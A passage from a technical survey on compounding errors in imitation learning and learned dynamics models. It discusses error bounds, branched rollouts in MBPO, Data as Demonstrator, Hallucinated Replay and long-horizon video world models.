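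On standard robot benchmarks, it found little variety in strategies. For sequences of 10 actions, the average number of strategies per state was 1.01 on Libero, 1.04 on Meta-World, 1.07 on the block-pushing task Push-T and 1.14 on the kitchen task. A network that outputs a single action sequence remained competitive on these benchmarks, so averaging over strategies is unlikely to be the main obstacle on them.

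The result was different on a physical surgical robot that had to grasp tissue on either of two sides. The estimate was 1.47 for 10 actions and 2.27 for 30. The network with a single output averaged the two movements and never succeeded. Another model reached 85% success despite learning only one of the two strategies. A policy therefore did not need to learn both strategies, as long as it did not average them.

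Zeng and colleagues describe frequent switching between strategies in the block-pushing and kitchen tasks, which seems to conflict with estimates so close to 1. But these estimates are averages over all states. An average of 1.07 would result if 7% of states had two strategies and the rest had one, and a robot that hesitates in just one of those states can fail the whole episode. Small differences, such as waiting one more step, may also fall within one cluster. Datres and colleagues' result therefore makes large-scale averaging an unlikely explanation on these benchmarks, but does not rule out brief moments of ambiguity.

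They also varied the execution length. Policies that predicted about 10 actions and executed 2 to 5 of them usually did best. Zeng and colleagues found a similar result for human demonstrations and short histories.

### Training noise and misleading validation loss

Two versions of a policy from the same training run can be almost equally accurate on recorded states but perform very differently in rollouts. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates a network's parameters using a small random batch of examples at a time. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) found that these small random updates barely affected the cloning loss but caused sharp swings in reward over long rollouts.

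The unstable plant x′ = 1.05x + u shows how this can happen. Suppose one version of a policy uses u = −0.08x and the next uses u = −0.03x. At a recorded state 0.001 from the target, their actions differ by only 0.00005, which is too small to notice in the loss. In a rollout, the first version shrinks deviations by 3% per step, to 0.2% of their initial size after 200 steps, while the second lets them grow by 2% per step, to 52 times their initial size.

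Unstable training therefore does not fully replace compounding errors as an explanation, because the random adjustment starts the problem and the feedback between the policy and the environment amplifies it. Block and colleagues found that several standard remedies did not help, but averaging the network's parameters over recent training steps worked well. In the example, averaging the two policies gives u = −0.055x, which is just enough to stop deviations from growing. Researchers who test only one saved version of each policy can mistake a swing in performance from unstable training for an effect of the method they are studying.

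The same mechanism makes it hard to choose the best version of a policy from its validation loss, the error on held-out demonstrations. When Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues introduced the Robomimic benchmark in 2021, they found that the version with the lowest validation loss could perform far worse than the best version from the same run. Cowling's single-arm experiments later showed that ranking different kinds of policy by validation loss can also nearly reverse their order by actual performance.

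Zeng and colleagues found that the best time to stop training depends on how often the policy observes. Diffusion policies often work best after the validation loss has started to rise, but in almost all their experiments, policies with short execution lengths performed best earlier in training than policies with long ones. They suggest that early stopping helps a network respond sensibly in unfamiliar states, which matters most when errors can feed back at every step. On the pill task, the last saved version of a long-history policy had a success rate up to 40% lower than an earlier one.

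This evidence is consistent with compounding but does not isolate it, because the compared policies also differ in network design. To avoid judging by a single version, the experimenters saved the policy every five passes through the data. They selected the five versions whose sampled actions were closest to the held-out ones and tested each in 500 simulated rollouts. Because they chose these five by validation error, they may have left a better version untested.

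Zeng and colleagues cite reports from two robotics companies, Generalist and Sunday Robotics, suggesting that validation loss becomes a strong predictor of success when the dataset is very large. This may be because a large dataset covers more of the states a policy reaches in use, so the held-out data is more like the rollouts. The companies published these reports on their own blogs about their own systems, so independent tests would be valuable.

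### Where compounding has been shown to matter

The experiments that come closest to isolating compounding errors have a few conditions in common:

- **Few or nearly identical demonstrations.** The table-leg policy needed a longer execution length with 100 demonstrations but not with 200, and the exact number surely depends on the task. Recordings as alike as the laps in the kart game can stay too narrow however many there are.
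- **A system that needs constant correction.** The simulated humanoid, where noise injection helped, is an example. Chunking can't replace the missing corrections in such a system.
- **A policy whose own reactions enlarge small errors.** Training noise can switch a policy between stable and unstable behavior without a visible change in loss. The harm is greatest when the policy reacts at every step and the episode is long.
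- **Mistakes that lead to places where the demonstrator never went.** The *Super Mario* policy that got stuck against obstacles learned to get free from examples in its own rollouts.

Human demonstrations usually combine at least one of these conditions with hidden memory. If a policy keeps pausing or repeating the same movement, giving it a longer history is easier to try first, because this needs no new work from the demonstrator.

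## Compounding error in learned dynamics models

CCIL calculated its corrective labels with a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Engineers also use such models to test actions or train policies without running the real system. CCIL looked only a single step ahead. To look further, a program feeds each prediction back into the model as the next input:

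ŝ₁ = f̂(s₀, a₀), ŝ₂ = f̂(ŝ₁, a₁), ŝ₃ = f̂(ŝ₂, a₂), …

When a learned dynamics model predicts several steps ahead, only its first input is a real state. Every later input contains the errors of earlier predictions, so the inputs drift away from the training data, where the model may be less accurate. A cloned policy's states drift in the same way, but a dynamics model's inputs drift even when the actions are fixed in advance.

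### The error after H steps

Let ε now be the largest distance between the model's prediction and the true next state when the model receives a real state. Let L be the model's *Lipschitz constant*, the largest factor by which one application of the model can increase the distance between two states, given the same action. If eₜ is the distance between the predicted and the real state after t steps, then

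eₜ₊₁ ≤ ‖f̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) − f̂(sₜ, aₜ)‖ + ‖f̂(sₜ, aₜ) − sₜ₊₁‖ ≤ L·eₜ + ε.

The model multiplies the old error by at most L and adds a new error of at most ε. Starting from e₀ = 0, the error is at most ε after one step, ε(1 + L) after two, and after H steps

e_H ≤ ε(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

For L = 1 the sum is simply εH. The table gives the bound for ε = 0.01.

| L | H = 10 | H = 50 | H = 100 |
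|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

The three models have the same one-step error and similar bounds after 10 steps, but very different ones after 50.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general bound that also covers random transitions. They measure error by the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The bound uses the smaller of the model's and the real system's Lipschitz constants.

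The real system's constant appears in the bound if we compare the model with the real system at the *predicted* state ŝₜ instead of the real state. But then ε must also limit the model's error at predicted states, which held-out recordings don't cover, so Asadi and colleagues assume that the error is at most ε for every state and action.

### Why the bound is often loose

The bound is exact for a system that multiplies its state by K at each step and a model that does the same but always adds ε, because every error then has the largest allowed size and points in the same direction. If the errors have random signs instead, the typical error after 50 steps with L = 1 and ε = 0.01 is 0.07, while the bound is 0.5.

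L also measures only the largest one-step growth in any direction. Suppose a system follows x′ = 0.5x + 2y and y′ = 0.5y. An error in y doubles when it passes into x, so L is about 2.1, and the bound for 50 steps is above 10¹⁴. But each coordinate's own error halves at every step, so the total error soon fades. If a model has the right coefficients and adds an error of up to 0.01 per step in any direction, its total error never exceeds 0.1.

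For a neural network, engineers usually know only an upper limit on L, which they get by multiplying the limits for each layer. Asadi and colleagues controlled this limit by capping the size of the network's weights. They trained models of two simple balancing tasks, Cart Pole on 15,000 transitions and Pendulum on 10,000, then trained policies inside the models over fairly long rollouts. The policies performed best on the original tasks when the models had an intermediate cap.

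A very low cap on L presumably prevents the network from fitting the real dynamics, which raises ε. Venkatraman (2017) describes another problem with a small L. When L is below 1, long predictions settle to an average, and a model of a fireplace video produces a nearly still image. The bound can therefore be small for a model that is useless for long predictions.

### Measurements of error growth

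In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) measured which properties of a task make errors grow. They trained small neural networks on 100 trajectories from artificial systems with three coordinates, and tested them on another 100. A single number, ρ, determined each system's stability, and systems with ρ below 1 were stable.

Stability had the largest effect on prediction error. In stable systems, the error rose over the first steps and then leveled off, as the bound does for L = 0.9. Predictions got worse quickly as ρ approached 1, and above 1 they diverged too fast to plot. Among very stable systems (ρ below 0.25), the exact value of ρ made little difference.

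Adding noise to the system raised the overall error without making it grow faster. So did increasing the number of coordinates from 3 to 81, as long as the system's strength of amplification stayed fixed. Part of the error came from the design of the test, because the effect of an action changed randomly from one trajectory to the next and no model could learn it. Removing the actions reduced the error about a hundredfold.

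Lambert and colleagues also compared model types on three simulated robots, and the ranking differed between robots. On recordings from a 27-gram flying robot, a model trained at a lower control frequency predicted more accurately, although each of its steps covered more time. They warn that errors usually leveled off only after the predictions had become useless for control. The models were small networks with direct access to the state, so the results don't necessarily carry over to models that predict video.

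### From wrong states to wrong values

The usual purpose of a long prediction is to estimate how much reward a policy will collect. If the reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance between states, Asadi and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's value in the model and its real value by

γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γL)),

where γ is the discount factor. For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.47 at L = 0.9, 0.9 at L = 1 and 9 at L = 1.1. They state the theorem only for L below ½, but the sum in their proof converges whenever γL is below 1. If a policy chooses the actions inside the model, L must include the policy's reactions to wrong states.

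A planner makes the problem worse because it selects the actions with the highest predicted reward. Suppose it compares 1,000 plans that are each worth 10 points, and the model's estimate of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best-looking plan will then appear to be worth about 13 points. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes how planners exploit model errors and can choose plans that would never work in reality.

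Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, bound the loss for a policy trained entirely inside a model. Let ε_m be the model's error at states visited by the policy that collected the data, measured by total variation distance, and let ε_π be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities since then. With rewards of absolute size up to r, the policy's real return is at least its return in the model minus

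2γr(ε_m + 2ε_π)/(1−γ)² + 4rε_π/(1−γ).

For γ = 0.99, r = 1, ε_m = 0.001 and an unchanged policy, the difference can be 19.8 points. Xu and colleagues' discounted bound for cloning also contains the square of 1/(1−γ), for the same reason.

Total variation distance causes the same problem here as the disagreement rate does for cloning with continuous actions. If the real system is deterministic, a prediction error of one millionth makes the bound useless. The Wasserstein distance avoids this, but the bound on it can grow exponentially.

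### Short rollouts from real states

The algorithm of Janner and colleagues, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), avoids long predictions by starting many short rollouts from recorded states:

1. The policy acts in the real environment, and the algorithm stores every transition.
2. It trains seven neural networks on these transitions, each of which predicts a distribution over next states.
3. It picks stored states at random and runs the current policy inside the model for k steps from each. At every step, it uses one of the networks chosen at random.
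4. It trains the policy on the predicted transitions and repeats the cycle.

These are called *branched rollouts*. Their length k no longer depends on the length of the task, because a learned estimate accounts for the reward after a rollout ends.

If ε_m′ is the model's error at states that the *current* policy visits, their bound on the loss simplifies to

2r · [ γᵏε_π/(1−γ)² + kε_m′/(1−γ) ].

The first term comes from starting the rollouts in states that an older policy reached, and it shrinks as the rollouts get longer. The second term grows with every predicted step. For γ = 0.99, r = 1, ε_π = 0.001 and ε_m′ = 0.0005, the bound is 20 without the model, 16.9 with 70-step rollouts and 50 with 500-step rollouts. A one-step rollout reduces the bound only if ε_m′ is smaller than ε_π.

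Engineers can measure ε_m on recorded data, but ε_m′ is harder to know. A cautious version of the theorem replaces ε_m′ with ε_m + 2ε_π. This sum is always larger than ε_π, so under this version the best k is 0 and the model is never worth using. Janner and colleagues therefore measured how the model's error changes as the policy moves away from the one that collected the data. The error increased, but more slowly when the model had more training data, which justifies short rollouts.

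MBPO kept the length of its model rollouts, k, at 1 step on three of its six simulated control tasks. It raised k during training from 1 to 15 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 1 to 25 on two other tasks, including a humanoid. Full episodes lasted 1,000 steps. On Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning method without a model did after 3 million.

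On Hopper, the model was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but these produced worse policies than shorter rollouts did, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate to learn from. Fixing the rollout length k at 1 kept much of the benefit. The policy did not appear to exploit the model, since its predicted and real returns were closely correlated.

The best rollout length can vary within one task, because the stored data determine both where the model is accurate and where rollouts start. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly.

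### What cloning and dynamics models have in common

A rollout of a dynamics model can be described as imitation. Venkatraman, Hebert and Bagnell (2015), in *Improving Multi-Step Prediction of Learned Time Series Models*, treat the model as the policy, its prediction as the action, and the recorded trajectory as the demonstrator. The environment only passes each prediction back to the model as its next input. In both rollouts and imitation, the learner's outputs determine its later inputs.

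Learned dynamics models differ from behavioral cloning mainly in the source of their labels. When a cloned policy reaches a new state, a demonstrator must label the right action there. A dynamics model needs only the next state, which sensors record whatever the action. An engineer can therefore run the current policy on the real system, record its failures, retrain the model on them, and repeat. This is DAgger without a human labeler, though the trials still take time and can damage the robot.

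These labels exist only for states that the real system can reach. Venkatraman gives the example of a pendulum on a string of length 1, whose position must lie on a circle. A model may predict the point (0.8, 0.7), which is 1.06 from the center, so no one can place the pendulum there and record its next state.

A cloned policy's mistake moves a real car, whereas a prediction error disappears when the program restarts its prediction from a new observation. However, a cloned policy can correct deviations as it goes, but a prediction with fixed actions can't. On the unstable plant x′ = 1.05x + u, a small error in the starting measurement grows by a factor of 131 over 100 steps, even with a perfect model. Long predictions of such a system are unreliable even if its demonstrator is easy to clone.

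### Training on the model's own predictions

A model that will receive its own predictions as inputs can also be trained on them as inputs. Venkatraman and colleagues' Data as Demonstrator (DaD) algorithm runs the model from the start of each recorded trajectory, pairs every predicted state x̂ₜ with the *recorded* next state xₜ₊₁, adds these pairs to the training data and retrains. After several rounds, it keeps the model with the lowest error on validation trajectories.

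Suppose the real system is x′ = 0.95x and the recording goes from 0.1 to 0.095 to 0.09025. If the model predicts 0.12 instead of 0.095, Data as Demonstrator (DaD) adds the training pair (0.12, 0.09025), which teaches the model to return to the recorded path after an error. But the real system would have gone from 0.12 to 0.114, so the new label is wrong for the real system. This does little harm if every prediction starts near the recorded paths, but it can mislead a planner that uses the model to predict what happens after a real disturbance to 0.12.

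DaD inherits DAgger's guarantee, so its result depends on how well a single model can fit all the collected pairs. The fit may be poor if different trajectories give conflicting labels for similar inputs.

Venkatraman, Boots and colleagues, in *Data as Demonstrator with Applications to System Identification*, tested DaD on linear models, including one of a toy slot car. Over 300-step predictions, DaD reduced the error on the first recording from 0.541 with the standard model to 0.029. The standard model was slightly unstable and multiplied some deviations by 1.0122 per step, or about 38-fold over 300 steps. DaD lowered this factor to 0.9986. On a second recording, where the standard model was already good, DaD reduced the error only from 0.0087 to 0.0079, and the standard model was better at some shorter horizons. Venkatraman, Capobianco and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Learning of Dynamics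 for Control*, extended DaD to systems with actions and used the models to control simulated and physical robots.

*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2016) analyzes a similar method called Hallucinated Replay, which runs the model and the real environment side by side with the same actions. The training input is the model's predicted state, and the target is the environment's real next state.

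The test was a simple video game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets, each with a moving bullseye. The model's only input was the current image, so it could not predict which way a bullseye would move, but it could predict everything else. A model trained only on real images had the lowest possible one-step error, but in rollouts its small mistakes produced images unlike any in the data. Whole targets disappeared within a few steps. Hallucinated Replay trained the model to produce sensible images even after a mistake, and only the planner that used this model played well.

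The method fails when the environment is random. Suppose the first step flips a coin, which then stays as it landed. The model's coin may land on tails when the real one lands on heads. Training on such pairs teaches the model that a coin lying on tails can turn to heads by itself. Talvitie notes that any method that compares sampled model rollouts with real ones has this problem.

Another failure occurs even in a deterministic game. If a predicted image is missing a target that the real next image contains, the model learns that targets can appear from nowhere. It then predicts worse images, which become training inputs. In one experiment, performance collapsed as the training rollouts grew longer, even though the set of models contained a perfect one. Training a separate model for each step of the rollout prevents this feedback but takes more resources. Short training rollouts also helped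 in the experiment, but they are not guaranteed to work.

### Losses over several steps and direct predictions

A *multi-step loss* compares the whole predicted trajectory with the recorded one. For a linear system without actions, x′ = Ax, it is the sum of ‖xₜ − Aᵗx₀‖² over the horizon. Training uses the same recordings as before but also adjusts the early predictions to make the later ones accurate, whereas DaD treats the early predictions as fixed inputs.

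This loss is much harder to minimize. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that a linear model's one-step loss has a simple exact solution, but its multi-step loss can have several local minima. The size of the training updates is also hard to control. If A is a single number a, the 50-step prediction changes by 50a⁴⁹ per unit change in a. This is 0.29 at a = 0.9 and about 5,300 at a = 1.1, so late errors produce updates that are either too small or too large. Unlike DaD, the method also requires a differentiable model.

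A model can avoid feeding back its predictions by predicting several steps ahead at once. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) uses a function that takes the current state and a sequence of h actions and predicts the state after the last action. Like action chunking, this uses one observation for several steps. The prediction can still be wrong, but it doesn't inherit errors from earlier predictions. But a recording contains few of the possible action sequences when h is large. With two possible actions and h = 20, there are more than a million.

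*Trajectory-based models* shorten this input by replacing the list of actions with a description of the controller that chooses them, and predict the state at a given time directly. Lambert and colleagues report that the method requires a controller given by an explicit formula. A few control gains are easy to supply as input, but the parameters of a large neural network policy are not.

### Long rollouts in current world models

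Large *world models* apply the same process to video. They generate future images from past images and, in robotics, from the robot's actions. Engineers use them as environments for training and testing robot policies. As of 2026, some can generate rollouts lasting tens of seconds.

Errors still accumulate in these rollouts. *Nano World Models* (2026) reports that its small video models produce plausible long rollouts but gradually lose image quality. These models generate each image by removing noise in steps, and adding more steps only partly reduced the decline. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to an already trained model, which slowed its loss of accuracy over longer rollouts but did not stop it.

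*GigaWorld-1* (2026) tested 40-second rollouts in pieces of about one second each. Throughout the rollouts, its model had the best image quality of those compared. The model keeps a summary of earlier images at several levels of detail. *Remembering What Matters for Long-Horizon Robotic World Models* (2026) also changes what the model remembers. Its experiments gave the models the true sequence of robot actions, so any drift came from the predictions alone. On recordings from the RT-1 robot dataset, the gap between its method and a model given the full history was small at first and widened with length. After 64 images, the method scored 0.204 for perceived difference from the real video, compared with 0.233 for the full-history model (lower is better).

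Such comparisons need a recording of what really happened. For actions that nobody has recorded, *WorldCycle* (2026) proposes a test with action sequences that cancel out. For instance, if a camera turns left and then back by the same angle, the last image should match the first. The test uses sequences of 125, 253 and 381 images with the same structure, so a larger mismatch in the longer ones suggests accumulated error. Comparing the first and last images isn't enough by itself, since a model that ignored every command and showed a still image would pass.

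These studies use different image measures and videos, so their results do not give a common figure for how many seconds of prediction are reliable. Similar images also don't guarantee that a policy will succeed on the real robot. For example, a gripper that closes 5 mm beside a cup changes few pixels but fails the task. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* considers long rollouts without new observations especially fragile when objects touch or when the camera can't see everything that matters. One remedy it lists is to return to real observations at intervals, which divides a long prediction into short ones.
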